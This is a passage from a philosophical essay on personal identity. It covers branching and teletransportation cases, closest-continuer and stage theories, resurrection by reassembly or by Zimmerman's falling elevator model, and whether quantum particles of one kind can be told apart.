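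A defender might compare the patient to a woman who becomes a widow when her husband drowns far away. Noonan discusses such events, which Peter Geach called "mere Cambridge changes", in which something new becomes true of a thing without any real change in it. But ceasing to exist doesn't seem to be a change of this kind. People fear death as something that happens to them, and nothing has happened to the patient on the operating table.

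Pruss directs the puzzle at memory theories, but a similar one arises for theories that base identity on the brain. Suppose surgeons put the left half of Ruth's brain into a new body and freeze the right half. A year later, a thief in another city thaws the frozen half and implants it in someone else's empty skull. If either half alone would have been enough for Ruth to survive, a non-branching clause implies that the thief ends her existence from a distance.

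### The closest continuer

Most people would say that the woman who walks out of the scanner is Ruth and the replica is somebody else. Robert Nozick's theory in *Personal Identity Through Time* (Nozick, 1981) has this result. He holds that a later thing is the original only if it is the original's closest continuer, meaning that it continues the original better than any rival does. It must also continue the original well enough to count as it. A continuer's properties have to grow out of the earlier thing's properties, so a body that forms by chance is not a continuer, however similar it is.

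Nozick's theory doesn't specify how to measure closeness, but for people he gives weight to both psychological and bodily continuity. The woman who walks out of the scanner has both, so she is a closer continuer than the replica. If the scanner destroys Ruth and a machine builds one replica, that replica may be close enough to be Ruth. If the machine builds two equally close replicas, neither is Ruth.

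The ranking is less clear when surgeons leave half of someone's brain in place and transplant the other half. Nozick is inclined to say that the person with the old body is the closer continuer, but hesitates. Perhaps the two are tied, or a continuer has to be closer than its rivals by a decisive margin.

The theory has even more trouble when the original is dying. Nozick imagines that surgeons have transplanted half of an ill man's brain into a healthy body, while his old body and the other half stay alive for an hour, two days or two weeks. If the old body had died immediately, he would have survived in the new one. It seems unfair to Nozick that anyone should be "doomed by an echo of his former self".

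Noonan distinguishes two versions of the theory that treat this case differently. On the local version, the closest continuer at the time is the original, even if it is about to die. The global version favours longer-lived continuers, so Ruth could be the woman on Mars even though a woman on Earth continues her more closely for a few days. Nozick thinks someone could live on in the new body after an overlap of one minute but not three years, and the overlap in the Branch-Line Case falls between these.

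If Ruth lives on as the woman on Mars, it is unclear where she is during the overlap. Nozick considers saying that she is temporarily absent, as a watch arguably is while it lies in pieces on a repairer's bench. But then the woman on Mars could commit a crime during those days, expecting to escape punishment. Ruth would take over when the woman on Earth died, and Ruth had not been there to commit the crime. Nozick thinks this view faces "a morass of difficulties".

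Nozick also imagines a beaming machine with a switch that determines whether it dissolves the traveller. If dissolving him costs much more, travellers might choose the cheaper setting and arrange for the person left behind to die in some other way. Nozick leaves open whether this would be a way to travel.

### The conflict with the only x and y principle

Nozick's theory violates the only x and y principle, because whether the woman on Mars is Ruth can depend on what happens to somebody else. Wiggins objected to theories of this kind using Hobbes's story in which someone builds a second ship from the discarded planks of the first. On such a theory, we could point to the ship that isn't the original and say that it would have been the original if the other ship hadn't existed. Wiggins found it absurd that a thing could have been identical to something other than what it is.

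Noonan thinks Nozick can avoid this objection by treating the candidates as stages, or portions of matter, that compete to be part of Ruth's history, rather than as ships or people. If both machines work, the matter on the Moon makes up a new woman. If only the machine on the Moon works, the same matter makes up Ruth, and the new woman never exists.

Avoiding Wiggins's objection leads to another problem. We could tell the woman on the Moon that she is lucky the machine on Mars worked, because otherwise she would never have existed. Yet that machine had no effect on her. If it had failed, a woman made of the same matter would have been assembled on the Moon in the same way and had the same conversations.

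Noonan considers this plainly absurd and restates the principle to rule it out. Under his version, two events that belong to one person's history in one situation must also belong to one person's history in any other situation that contains all the events of that history. A difference elsewhere that causes no real change in those events can't affect whether they belong to the same person.

The restated principle is very plausible, but someone can reject it without contradiction. In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Slors (2004) defends Nozick's theory as externalist, meaning that a person's identity can depend on things outside her. Some facts clearly are like this. For example, a signed document is someone's last will only if she didn't sign another one later. But a document can gain or lose the status of a last will while remaining the same document, whereas Nozick's theory makes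 the existence of the woman on the Moon depend on her rival.

### Two people who shared their past

David Lewis's answer satisfies the only x and y principle. He thought two people can share temporal parts, or stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, two people were sitting in Ruth's chair before the scan in the Branch-Line Case. One dies on Earth within days, and the other lives for decades on Mars. Each was there from the beginning, so neither's existence or survival depends on the absence of a rival.

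On this view, the number of people in the chair depends on what happens later. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, asks why two people who each weigh 150 pounds don't weigh 300 pounds together. Lewis can answer that they share a single stage, which weighs 150 pounds. He also allows us to count them as one for the time being, just as we would say that someone crossing a stretch shared by two roads has one road to cross. Sider doesn't think this is really counting, because counting people means finding how many numerically distinct people there are.

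Lewis hoped to show that identity and psychological continuity can both be what matters in survival. Parfit objected that this fails for the person who dies. Before the scan, her current stage is psychologically continuous with the later life on Mars, so she has the continuity that is supposed to matter, but someone else will live that life.

*Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (Lewis, 1983) replies that the shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it can't want survival for one of them and not the other. At most it can have a plural desire, either the weak desire that at least one of us survives or the strong desire that all of us do.

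Lewis used a form of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber to show that the weak desire is the important one. Technicians periodically record a customer's mind, and if she has a fatal accident, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body. On Lewis's view, her stages up to the recording are shared by two people, one of whom dies in the accident while the other lives on. Someone who would be satisfied with this insurance, apart from any worries about getting a new body, mainly has the weak desire.

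Sider answers that what matters to a person need not depend on what she can want. If someone in a coma will wake up in a year and be tortured, that matters to her now, even though she can't want anything. Similarly, if two people now share all their thoughts but only one of them will be tortured later, the torture could matter only to her.

Lewis's reply is also weaker after the scan, when the woman on Earth has thoughts that the woman on Mars doesn't share. When she hears about her heart, she can want *herself* to survive, and on Lewis's account, looking after the woman on Mars can't satisfy that desire. The insurance might satisfy a customer before the recording, but it offers much less to one who is dying afterward.

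### People as stages

Sider proposes a stage theory like Hawley's, on which a person *is* a momentary stage. "Ruth will be on Mars" is true if the present stage has the right relation to a later stage that is on Mars. Before the scan in the Branch-Line Case, it is therefore true both that Ruth will be dying on Earth and that she will be healthy on Mars.

This doesn't make the later women identical, because two predictions can both be true without any single later stage fulfilling both. Ruth will be the woman on Earth, and she will be the woman on Mars, but she won't be both at once. There was also only one person in the chair, since only one stage was there.

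After the scan, however, the stage on Earth has the right relation to the later stages in the hospital but not to those on Mars, so the woman on Earth will die. This result seems sensible, but the theory reaches it by denying that people persist in the usual sense. Ruth was once a girl because an earlier stage, numerically distinct from her, was a girl and had the right relation to her. On this theory, strictly speaking, numerically the same person never exists both before and after a scan, because no one lasts that long.

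### What matters without identity

Parfit thinks the best description of the case with two replicas is the simplest one, which is that Ruth and the replicas are three different people. Uzquiano, in *What Matters in Survival*, explains that Parfit doesn't think any hidden fact makes this description the true one. But Parfit thinks Ruth's relation to each replica contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Since she isn't identical to either replica, what matters can't be identity.

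If Ruth would have what matters with a single replica on Mars, it seems that making a second one on the Moon couldn't take that away. The idea behind the only x and y principle is therefore more plausible for what matters than for identity, since the relation that matters can hold twice, while Ruth can't be identical to two different women. McGinn, in *Bodily Identity*, extends the point to bodies. Dividing a body into two living ones is not the same as obliterating it, even though the original body isn't identical to either of them.

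Other philosophers resist this conclusion. Sider reports that Ernest Sosa considers division as bad as death, while Mark Johnston thinks division stretches concern and fear beyond the circumstances in which they normally apply. Johnston can agree that division isn't like death and still hold that identity has its usual importance in actual life.

Parfit applies his view to the dying original as well. The traveller's replica loves the same wife, will look after the children and can finish writing the traveller's book. Parfit (1987) says the traveller should regard this prospect as "about as good as ordinary survival", though in the original story the traveller finds these facts only slightly consoling.

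His reluctance is understandable, because the replica continues the man who pressed the button but has none of the thoughts the traveller has had since. If the traveller dies after three days, three days of memories and decisions are lost, and if he lived another ten years, the man on Mars would be a poor substitute. Parfit can accept this more easily than someone who believes identity is important, because he thinks that what matters in survival comes in degrees. His claim is therefore most convincing when the original dies soon after the scan.

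### Whether immanent causation favours the original

Psychological continuity alone can't explain why the woman who walks out of the scanner, rather than the replica, should be Ruth, because both have the same memories, plans and character at the moment of the scan. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a duplicating machine with an "in" box and an "out" box that look alike. The two people who wake up in them each think they are the original, and neither can tell whether she is right by examining her own mind.

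But immanent causation connects Ruth only to the woman on Earth, since the replica depends on Ruth through a record. This favours the woman on Earth even if her mind is worse off. Suppose the scanner damages her memory instead of her heart, so that she forgets the past year while the replica remembers it. It is much more natural to say that Ruth has lost some of her memory than that she has gone to Mars and left a stranger in her body. Psychological continuity alone would suggest that she has gone to Mars, because the replica is psychologically closer to her.

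| Case | Closer by psychological continuity | Closer by immanent causation |
|---|---|---|
| The original is unharmed and there is one replica | Neither | The original |
| The original loses a year of memories and there is one replica | The replica | The original |
| The original is destroyed and there are two replicas | Neither | Neither, because both come from a record |
| Surgeons transplant both halves of a brain | Neither | Neither, because both come directly from the original |

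Immanent causation could be one factor in Nozick's theory, or it could be necessary for survival. If it is only a factor, it favors the original while she lives, but a replica may still be Ruth once she is gone. This again violates the only x and y principle. If immanent causation is necessary, the replica was never a candidate. The woman on Earth is Ruth whether or not anybody builds a copy, and the principle holds. The drawback is that Ruth dies whenever the scanner destroys her, even if the machine on Mars builds only one replica.

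One might try to avoid this consequence by distinguishing copying from moving. Nozick describes a process that transfers the patterns in a dying person's brain to a blank brain while removing them from the old one. If the process couldn't work without removing the patterns, it could never leave the original intact or produce two replicas from one brain. The duplication argument then wouldn't apply to it, but would still apply to a process that records the patterns, since someone could use the record again to make a second replica.

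Requiring immanent causation doesn't solve the problem of division. When an amoeba divides, its earlier states directly produce the states of both new amoebae, and each half of a divided and transplanted brain carries on the activity it had before. If Ruth could survive as either half alone, anyone who requires immanent causation for survival must still add a non-branching clause, say that two people were there all along, or accept a loss of identity that may not matter.

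## Restoring a destroyed body: the same molecules or a causal link

A replica built from a scan of Ruth contains none of her matter, and its causal link to her runs through a record. If the replica isn't Ruth, either of these facts could be the reason. Philosophers can separate them by imagining two ways of restoring a body that no longer exists. Suppose a fire reduces Ruth's body to ash and gas. Someone with enough power might gather her original atoms and put them back in their old arrangement. This would restore her matter, but the restorer, rather than her earlier body, would determine how it was arranged. Alternatively, her body might, as it died, directly cause a living body made entirely of different matter to appear somewhere else. In both cases, no unbroken series of living bodies connects Ruth to the person who appears.

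Most work on these cases comes from philosophers of religion, because many religious people believe that God will raise the dead. Merricks writes in *The Resurrection of the Body* that Christian thinkers over the centuries have most often held that God will gather up the body's old particles.

### Two ships of Theseus

The Athenians are said to have preserved the ship of their hero Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes added a man who saves every old plank and puts them together in their original order, making a second ship. The repaired ship has followed an unbroken path, and at each stage it shared most of its matter with the stage before. The ship made of old planks has all the original matter, but for years that matter was a growing pile of timber. If original matter and an unbroken path were each enough for identity, both ships would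 be the ship of Theseus, and so they would be the same ship even though there are two of them.

Baber (2024), in *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival*, holds that the repaired ship is the original because it is the closer continuer. If nobody had repaired the ship, and the collector had taken it apart and rebuilt it, the rebuilt ship would have been the original. Baber accepts that which ship is the original can depend on whether a rival exists, because people partly decide what counts as the same ship or house. For example, an insurer may have to decide whether dismantling a ship voids its policy, and a tax assessor may have to decide whether a remodelled house keeps its historic status.

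The two ships are a poor test of whether matter counts by itself, because we may prefer the repaired ship for its path, for the overlap of matter between its stages, or for the direct causal link between its earlier and later shapes. Its frame holds its shape while carpenters fit each new plank, whereas the collector has to follow the original design.

### Dismantling and reassembly

The case for reassembly is stronger when no other object competes to be the original. When museum staff glue together the pieces of an ancient vase, people say the staff have recovered the vase. Scaltsas (1981), in *Identity, Origin and Spatiotemporal Continuity*, argues that the vase ceased to exist when it broke and that the restored vase is numerically the same one. Likewise, a prefabricated house ceases to exist when its owner stacks the walls in the yard, and the same house exists again when the walls go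 back up. In another example, a mother accidentally knocks down a pile of toy cubes that has stood in her son's room for two years. If she rebuilds it, he has his old pile back.

Scaltsas concludes that the object itself need not follow an unbroken path, as long as its form, parts or matter does. When carpenters rebuild a ship plank by plank, only the form follows an unbroken path, and in the case of the prefabricated house only the parts do. As a case where only the matter does, Scaltsas imagines splitting all the molecules in a lump of some compound into their elements and then recombining them.

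These conditions can't each be sufficient for identity, because Hobbes's two ships would then both be the original, one by its form and the other by its parts. The condition about matter is too weak even when there is only one candidate, since Scaltsas also says that nobody could recover a chair from its ashes, although the chair's atoms still exist.

Scaltsas thinks recovery depends partly on people's skills and intentions. Breaking a vase might end its existence in a society that can't mend it but not in one that can. If the boy's jealous brother knocks down the pile and builds one just like it as his own, it is a new pile. If an artist melts a wax statue as soon as it is finished and recasts it from the same mould, the result is a second statue, but the same recasting could restore a statue that had stood in the studio for ten years. This seems a fair account of how people talk about piles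 and statues, but it is much harder to believe that whether a woman is Ruth depends on whether her restorer intended to bring Ruth back.

Olson (2018), in *Radical resurrection and divine commands*, explains the successful cases differently. When a jeweller takes a watch apart, most of its structure remains in the gears and springs, so a watchmaker could tell from the heap what sort of watch it was. The Colossus of Rhodes, a giant statue that fell in an earthquake in 226 BC, kept no such structure after people melted down its metal. If a Las Vegas hotel rebuilt it today, even from the original atoms, Olson thinks the result would be a replica. There is no natural way to put the atoms back together, just as there is none for the grains of a sandcastle.

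This explanation makes causation relevant to reassembly. The potter's work gave each piece of the vase its curve, and the museum staff only join the edges. The atoms from Ruth's ashes don't fit together in this way, so whoever reassembles them has to supply nearly all of the arrangement.

### The burnt manuscript and the boy of ten

Van Inwagen turned this point into an argument against resurrection by reassembly. In *The Possibility of Resurrection* (1978), he imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in the handwriting of the theologian Augustine, which they say heretics burnt in 457 and God recreated the next year. Van Inwagen thinks that not even God could have done this. God could make a perfect copy, but it would not have existed while Augustine was alive.

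One of the monks answers that God collected the atoms of the original and put them back in the same relations to one another. Van Inwagen replies that the atoms in the ink marks would then be where they are because of God's activity, not Augustine's. He compares this to a father who accidentally knocks down his daughter's house of blocks and puts every block back where she had it. When a visitor asks whether this is the house she built that morning, the father admits that it isn't.

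That is the opposite of Scaltsas's verdict on the mother who rebuilds her son's pile. The two verdicts may be compatible, because "the house she built" draws attention to who built it, while "his pile" doesn't. But if they are, the father's answer doesn't show that this is a numerically different house. A watch is still the same watch after a jeweller who didn't make it puts it back together.

The argument is stronger for living bodies. At each moment, Ruth's atoms are where they are because of the processes that make up her life. This remains largely true for a short time after her death, so van Inwagen allows that a corpse could become the same living person again if it had not decayed too far. But after a cremation, he says, "the causal chain has been irrevocably broken". If God put the atoms back, they would be in those positions because of a miracle rather than because of Ruth's life.

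The pause in her life is therefore only part of the trouble. *A Reply to Anders' 'Mind, Mortality and Material Being'* (Atkinson, 2016) explains van Inwagen's later distinction between suspending a life and disrupting it. If someone could cool a cat almost to absolute zero without damaging it, its life would stop, but its undisturbed particles would keep their relations to one another. A small stimulus after thawing might start the same life again. A bomb disrupts the cat's life, and so does a natural death followed by perhaps fifteen minutes of decay at room temperature. On van Inwagen's view, a disrupted life can never resume.

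Van Inwagen separately argues that original matter in its original arrangement is not sufficient for identity. He supposes that none of his present atoms belonged to him when he was ten. God could then collect the atoms that made up the boy in 1952 and put them back in their old arrangement without harming the man. If reassembly were enough for identity, the man and the boy could face each other and each truly say "You are me". A few carbon atoms probably did stay in his neurons, but God could replace those, and the boy would still be almost entirely a reassembly.

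A defender of resurrection by reassembly can add the condition that there is only one candidate. Mooney, in *The Possibility of Resurrection by Reassembly*, suggests that if God assembles two people from atoms that once made up St Paul, neither is Paul, but that a single one could be. This condition blocks the argument from the boy of ten, but it violates the only x and y principle, which holds that whether x and y are identical depends only on facts about x and y.

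It doesn't deal with another of Olson's cases. By an enormous coincidence, a woman living a thousand years from now might consist, for one instant, of exactly the atoms that make up Ruth today, in the same arrangement. She would have no rival at the time, but she would already have existed for years and plainly wouldn't be Ruth. The defender could require that the atoms not already belong to somebody else's life. A natural explanation of this requirement is that the woman's own earlier states put the atoms where they are, and van Inwagen thinks reassembly lacks this kind of causal link.

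Some objections to reassembly matter only to believers. A sinner might escape judgement by having his particles destroyed, or by eating other people so that God could not restore all of them at once. Mooney suggests that God could solve the cannibal problem by raising the people at different times, or by making one particle exist in two places at once.

Van Inwagen suggested that God secretly removes each corpse, or at least its brain, at death and leaves an imitation for people to bury or burn. In a 1997 postscript, he said this story shows that resurrection is possible but probably gets the method wrong. Zimmerman compared finding a dead brain in a skull to finding a dinosaur skeleton in the ground. God could have planted either one to mislead us, but Zimmerman didn't find this a satisfying account of how God acts.

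### The falling elevator

Zimmerman wanted to explain how a body could escape destruction and still leave a real corpse. He called his proposal the falling elevator model, after cartoon characters who survive a plunging elevator by jumping out just before it hits the ground. Applied to Ruth, it works as follows:

1. Just before Ruth's body loses its living form, God gives each of its particles the power to produce another particle in a distant place, or in the distant future.
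2. Each new particle appears at the same distance and in the same direction from the old one. The new particles therefore have the old arrangement *because* the old particles had it.
3. The old particles stay where they are and become a corpse.
4. The new particles make up a living body, and the corpse is not alive.
5. Ruth's life therefore continues only in the new body, and she goes with it.

Zimmerman accepts that the body travels even though none of its particles do, because he thinks a living body persists through the right causal connections between its stages, whatever particles it consists of. The case resembles the one in Ruth's kitchen where old matter directly caused new matter at noon, except that here the new matter appears somewhere else, and possibly much later.

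This requires a cause to act directly across a gap. The traditional objection was that nothing can act where it isn't present. Zimmerman answers that, taken strictly, this principle would require every cause to occupy the same place and time as its effect, so no influence could ever spread. He adds that physicists take direct influence at a distance seriously as an explanation of some quantum experiments. A gap in a person's existence also seems conceivable. In *How to Live Forever Without Saving Your Soul*, Merricks points out that people easily understand a story about a time machine that takes its passenger to the future without passing through the times between.

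Zimmerman also proposes a test for whether causation across a gap is immanent. Suppose Ruth's last state before the gap is at time *t* and her first state after it is at time *t\**. Then:

- Her state at *t* must be a partial cause of her state at *t\**.
- At no time in between may there be conditions sufficient by themselves to produce her state at *t\**.

The second condition rules out teletransportation because, while the radio signal is on its way to Mars, the signal and the machine waiting for it are together enough to produce the replica. Unlike Vander Laan's definition of immanent causation, this test doesn't require us to know already whether the woman on Mars is Ruth. However, it has the strange consequence that Ruth may survive if her body acts across years of empty time, but not if an ordinary physical process carries the same influence from one place to the other.

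### Rivals and the two-brained creature

If the particles left on Earth also made up a living body, Ruth's life would divide in two. Zimmerman thinks that a perfectly even division ends the original life, so she survives only if one of the two sets of particles is dead.

Timing is also a problem. God might have given Ruth's particles the same power when she was twenty, without anyone noticing. A living woman of twenty would then appear in the next world while Ruth carried on as usual. This woman would have the same causal link to the young Ruth as the resurrected woman has to the dying one, yet it seems clear that Ruth would have stayed on Earth. Zimmerman therefore adds that if one stage of a life leads by immanent causation to two later stages at different times, the earlier one continues the life. This is a closest continuer theory, and it conflicts with the "only x and y" principle.

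Zimmerman, who believes in souls, is inclined to agree with critics who find such a theory as implausible as body-snatching. But he argues that van Inwagen, who holds that a person lasts exactly as long as her life, can't avoid the theory either.

His argument begins with van Inwagen's example of Neocerberus, an intelligent, amoeba-like creature with two brains and two "organs of maintenance", which control its breathing, pulse and metabolism. The two organs send the same signals, so either could run the body alone. If surgeons cut the creature down the middle, two new creatures result, and van Inwagen says that Neocerberus no longer exists. He says it would also have died if they had destroyed one half instead, because the surviving half, now directed by only one organ, would have a new life. So Neocerberus's fate doesn't depend on whether the other half lives.

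Zimmerman changes the creature so that this answer no longer works. In Leftycerberus, only the signal that arrives first has any effect, and each organ takes over when the other tires. This change of control doesn't seem fatal, since a pacemaker can take over a person's heartbeat without ending her life. Suppose the right organ is in control when surgeons destroy the left half. The right organ keeps directing the creature's life, so van Inwagen has no reason to say the life ends. But if the surgeons instead remove the left half and keep it alive, the creature has divided, and van Inwagen should say the original no longer exists, even though the right half has the same history in both cases.

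Van Inwagen might answer that the halves are not equals, and that Leftycerberus survives as whichever half is in control, even if the other half also lives. Zimmerman makes this answer difficult with a version of the case in which each signal has an even chance of arriving first. Neither half then stays in control for long, and the switching doesn't harm the creature. The creature seems able to survive losing one half, but it is hard to see how it could be identical to either half if both lived.

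A materialist could avoid this problem by holding that each organism has something that can't divide. Mooney describes a proposal by Jonathan Jacobs and Timothy O'Connor that each organism has a unique component with no qualities of its own, and that the organism goes wherever this component goes. The proposal is consistent with the only x and y principle, but the component is no easier to detect than a soul.

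Baber accepts that rivals can affect the identity of ships but not the survival of people. If God can make each of Ruth's particles produce another at her death, a demon could make each of them produce a second one at the same time, leaving two equally good living continuers. On the closest continuer theory, Ruth would then cease to exist, even though the demon had done nothing to the body God had provided for her. Baber thinks the demon would succeed in name only, because Ruth would still have everything that matters to her in survival.

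Baber's solution is the stage theory, on which a person survives as any later stage that has the right relation to her present one. Ruth then survives as both women, and the demon can't harm her by adding more. If her particles produced another living body when she was twenty, she also survives as that woman and might one day meet her younger self in the next world.

Baber prefers the stage theory to Lewis's view that two people share their early stages. Zimmerman considers another option for believers in temporal parts, which he takes from Mark Johnston. A person's own attitudes could determine which series of stages she refers to as "I". Someone who came to identify with her replicas could then survive teletransportation. Baber objects that we can't become immortal by changing what we identify with, any more than a fat man can lose weight by identifying with a thin one.

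The stage theory handles the demon case by giving up numerical identity over time, but it leaves open whether survival depends on the same molecules or a causal link. Baber says that Ruth survives if the new particles provide the relation that joins the stages of a person, but doesn't settle what that relation is.

### Objections to the model

William Hasker lists Kevin Corcoran and Hud Hudson among the philosophers who accepted Zimmerman's proposal, and himself, Olson and David Hershenov among its critics. Lewis objected early on that a body reproduced exactly as it was at the point of death would immediately die. Zimmerman replies that God could heal it at once, just as God could have healed it a moment earlier on Earth.

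Mooney reports three more objections. Olson argues that the model requires a last instant of life and an exact boundary between living and dying, because the final living arrangement has to cause the new one. Hershenov doubts that a body could survive when all its particles are duplicates. Others object that nobody really dies on this model, since people jump to the next world just before they would die. Mooney considers this last objection the most serious.

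In *A Problem for Christian Materialism*, Knuths adds an objection from the Gospel of John, in which Jesus raises Lazarus four days after his death. In the story, the body in the tomb seems to come back to life, but on Zimmerman's model that body is not Lazarus, who has already gone elsewhere. These last two objections give believers a reason to doubt that God acts this way, but they don't show that a body couldn't survive if God did.

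A more fundamental objection is that particles can't acquire powers foreign to their nature, and Zimmerman offers a second version for anyone who accepts it. If Frederick the Great orders his servants to bring him the tallest man in the kingdom, who arrives depends on his subjects' heights as well as on the order. Similarly, God could decree that there be a body just like Ruth's at her death, without specifying what hers was like. The details of the new body would then depend directly on the old one and not on a blueprint in God's mind.

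This version seems weaker, because it would also support the monks' claim. God could decree that there be a manuscript just like the one Augustine wrote, and the ink would lie where it does because of how Augustine moved his pen. Yet Zimmerman agrees with van Inwagen that nothing made after the fire could be the original manuscript. Zimmerman could reply that living things sustain themselves and manuscripts don't. But a body that reappears by decree isn't sustaining itself either, whereas in the first version Ruth's own particles at least produce their successors.

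### Matter against causation

Mooney tries to combine original matter with a causal link. He first imagines that the scattering of a dead person's particles causes them to come back together by their own powers. It seems to him that the same person would return. He doubts that particles have such powers, so he instead imagines God decreeing that any particles lost through Paul's death and decay should reassemble into someone like Paul. If Paul had never lived, no particles would meet this description and the decree would produce nothing.

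This gives Paul's history a role in selecting the particles, but the words "like Paul" still determine their arrangement. If God decreed that Peter's particles form someone like Paul, they would do so in the same way. The decree therefore seems to add little except the original matter to the causal link in Zimmerman's second version.

The case in which the particles return by themselves is more useful for comparison because, together with the earlier cases, it covers every combination of original or new matter, with or without direct causation.

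| How the new body arises | Original particles? | Does the old body directly cause the new arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| God gathers the particles and arranges them | Yes | No |
| The particles come back together by their own powers | Yes | Yes |
| Each dying particle produces a new one elsewhere | No | Yes |
| A machine builds the body from a scan | No | No |

The two cases with original particles differ only in what causes the arrangement. If Ruth survives when her particles return by themselves but not when God arranges them, the difference must be causal, and original matter is not enough. The argument from the boy of ten also supports the claim that original matter is not enough, without relying on a judgement about causes.

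It is less certain that causation is enough without the original matter. Philosophers disagree about the falling elevator model, which tests this. Someone who shares Hershenov's doubt can hold that survival requires both a direct causal link and some overlap of matter, since ordinary bodies have both. Zimmerman's model gives them no reason to change their mind unless they already find it plausible that Ruth would survive. The two kinds of restoration are therefore stronger evidence that the same matter is not sufficient for survival than that causation is.

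Both also assume that there is a fact about which particles are the original ones. Zimmerman notes that the smallest particles in a body obey statistical laws that lead many people to say they "lack individuality". If they do, Ruth's body may not, strictly speaking, consist of the same particles from one moment to the next even while she is alive, and it is unclear what God would have to collect to give her back her original particles.

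## Whether two molecules of the same kind can be told apart

Replacing Ruth's molecules with exact copies assumes that a different molecule could be in the same place and state as the original. That is also harder to make sense of if there is no fact about which particles are her original ones. Quantum mechanics, the physics of matter at very small scales, gives some reason to doubt this assumption. The simplest case is swapping two particles of the same kind, such as two electrons.

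### Exchanging two electrons

Physicists describe a pair of particles with a wave function, ψ(x₁, x₂). Squaring its size gives the probability of finding the particles at positions x₁ and x₂. Suppose there is one particle in a state α, at the left end of a bench, and one in a state β, at the right end. For an electron and a proton, we could simply write α(x₁)β(x₂). For two particles of the same kind, the standard wave function is

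ψ(x₁, x₂) = [α(x₁)β(x₂) ± β(x₁)α(x₂)] / √2

The plus sign applies to bosons, such as photons and helium-4 atoms, and the minus sign to fermions, such as electrons and protons. Exchanging the two particles swaps x₁ and x₂, which gives

ψ(x₂, x₁) = ± ψ(x₁, x₂)

Exchanging two identical particles leaves their wave function unchanged if they are bosons and reverses its sign if they are fermions. Squaring removes the sign, so |ψ(x₂, x₁)|² = |ψ(x₁, x₂)|². Every probability in quantum mechanics comes from such a square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) therefore states that no observation at any time can distinguish the exchanged state from the original.

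Whether two particles of the same kind can be told apart affects how physicists count their arrangements. Suppose two such particles can each be in either of two boxes, and every permitted arrangement is equally probable.

| Particles | Both in the left box | Both in the right box | One in each box | Chance of one in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 way | 1 way | 2 ways | 1/2 |
| Bosons | 1 way | 1 way | 1 way | 1/3 |
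| Fermions | None | None | 1 way | 1 |

Classical physics counts "this one left, that one right" and the reverse as two arrangements. Quantum mechanics counts them as one.

The sign matters when particles could have changed places unobserved. Suppose detectors register two electrons, and later register two again. Either each electron stayed on its own side or they crossed over. Quantum mechanics gives each possibility an amplitude, a number whose squared size is a probability. Let *d* be the amplitude for staying and *s* the amplitude for crossing. If the electrons had simply done one or the other without our knowing which, we would expect to add the probabilities, |d|² + |s|². The correct result for particles of the same kind is

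|d ± s|²

If *d* and *s* are equal, bosons produce this pair of detections twice as often as simple addition predicts, and fermions never produce it. But if the particles cannot cross over, *s* is zero and both formulas give |d|². Goyal (2026) uses this case in *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts* to explain why physicists can treat electrons in separate traps as two lasting things.

### Whether particles are individuals

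*Understanding Permutation Symmetry* reports that Max Born and Werner Heisenberg concluded in the 1920s that the "individuality of the corpuscle is lost". The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote: "Even in principle one cannot demand an alibi of an electron!" On this reading, particles of one kind are not individuals. An atom can contain two electrons without any fact about which is which, much as a bank account can contain two pounds without any fact about which pound is which. Logicians have developed a theory of "quasi-sets" for such collections, which have a number of members but no order.

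French and Krause (2006), in *Identity in physics*, compare this "Received View" with the view that particles are individuals, just as books, tables and people are. French holds that quantum statistics is compatible with both. If particles are individuals, there may be only one way to have one in each box because the other combinations are never available to them. The laws preserve the symmetry of a wave function, so if the universe began with only symmetric and antisymmetric states, no others would ever occur. The drawback is that each particle's identity then makes no observable difference and may have to be a bare "thisness" beyond its properties.

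Simon Saunders tried to explain how two particles can be distinct without appealing to bare thisness. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which each has the opposite spin to the other. Neither has the opposite spin to itself, so there must be two of them, even if no property belongs to only one. Critics object that the relation presupposes two electrons and so can't explain why there are two. In *Indistinguishability* (2016), Saunders also argues that classical particles of the same kind can obey the same exchange rule, and that the rule neither requires nor rules out following a particle over time. If so, Ruth's molecules might have traceable histories even though exchanging their labels makes no difference.

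The third reading denies that the labels 1 and 2 in the wave function name particles. Dennis Dieks and Andrea Lubberdink argue in *How Classical Particles Emerge From the Quantum World* (2010) that physicists mistake a feature of the notation for a feature of the particles. We can instead pick out electrons by their states. Location, for example, distinguishes an electron in a laboratory from one in the Andromeda galaxy. Dieks adds in *Quantum Individuality* (2023) that the world doesn't fundamentally consist of particles, but that once particles emerge, they are distinguishable and have identities.

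The dispute is clearest over a single trapped particle. Physicists once kept a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, isolated in a trap and called it Priscilla. On Dieks's approach, the name refers to a real individual. *Identical Particles in Quantum Mechanics* (2021) discusses Décio Krause's reply that the positron has only "mock individuality", which it loses as soon as the trap opens or a second positron joins it. Experiments don't settle this, because both sides predict the same results. Krause himself, writing with Arenhart and Bueno in *The Non-Individuals Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2020), says that non-individuality primarily concerns the metaphysics of the theory.

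### Following a molecule through a body

Goyal takes a middle position, that a particle's identity over time depends on circumstances and comes in degrees. In classical physics, an ideal observer could follow two identical particles through a collision without disturbing them, but in quantum mechanics, looking closely enough to follow them changes the collision. Goyal concludes that while the particles interact, we no longer have grounds for saying that two separate, lasting particles exist. Suppose a helium ion, which has one electron, captures a free electron and later releases one. On Goyal's view, there is no fact about whether the released electron is the captured one. In a bubble chamber, by contrast, well-separated electrons leave separate tracks, and each track belongs to one electron.

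Molecules in a body resemble the electrons in the bubble chamber more than those in the helium atom. At body temperature, a water molecule has a typical quantum wavelength of about 0.02 nanometres, while its neighbours are about 0.3 nanometres away. The wave functions of whole molecules hardly overlap, so it usually makes sense to say that each molecule followed its own path. Inside a molecule, the electrons' wave functions do overlap, as in helium. But electrons make up less than a thousandth of a body's mass, and nearly all the rest is in atomic nuclei, which stay well apart.

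On Goyal's or Dieks's view, most of Ruth's matter has a history that someone could in principle trace, and the carbon that biologists dated in neurons really has been there for decades. On the Received View, such statements are useful approximations, and there is strictly no fact about which carbon atom is which.

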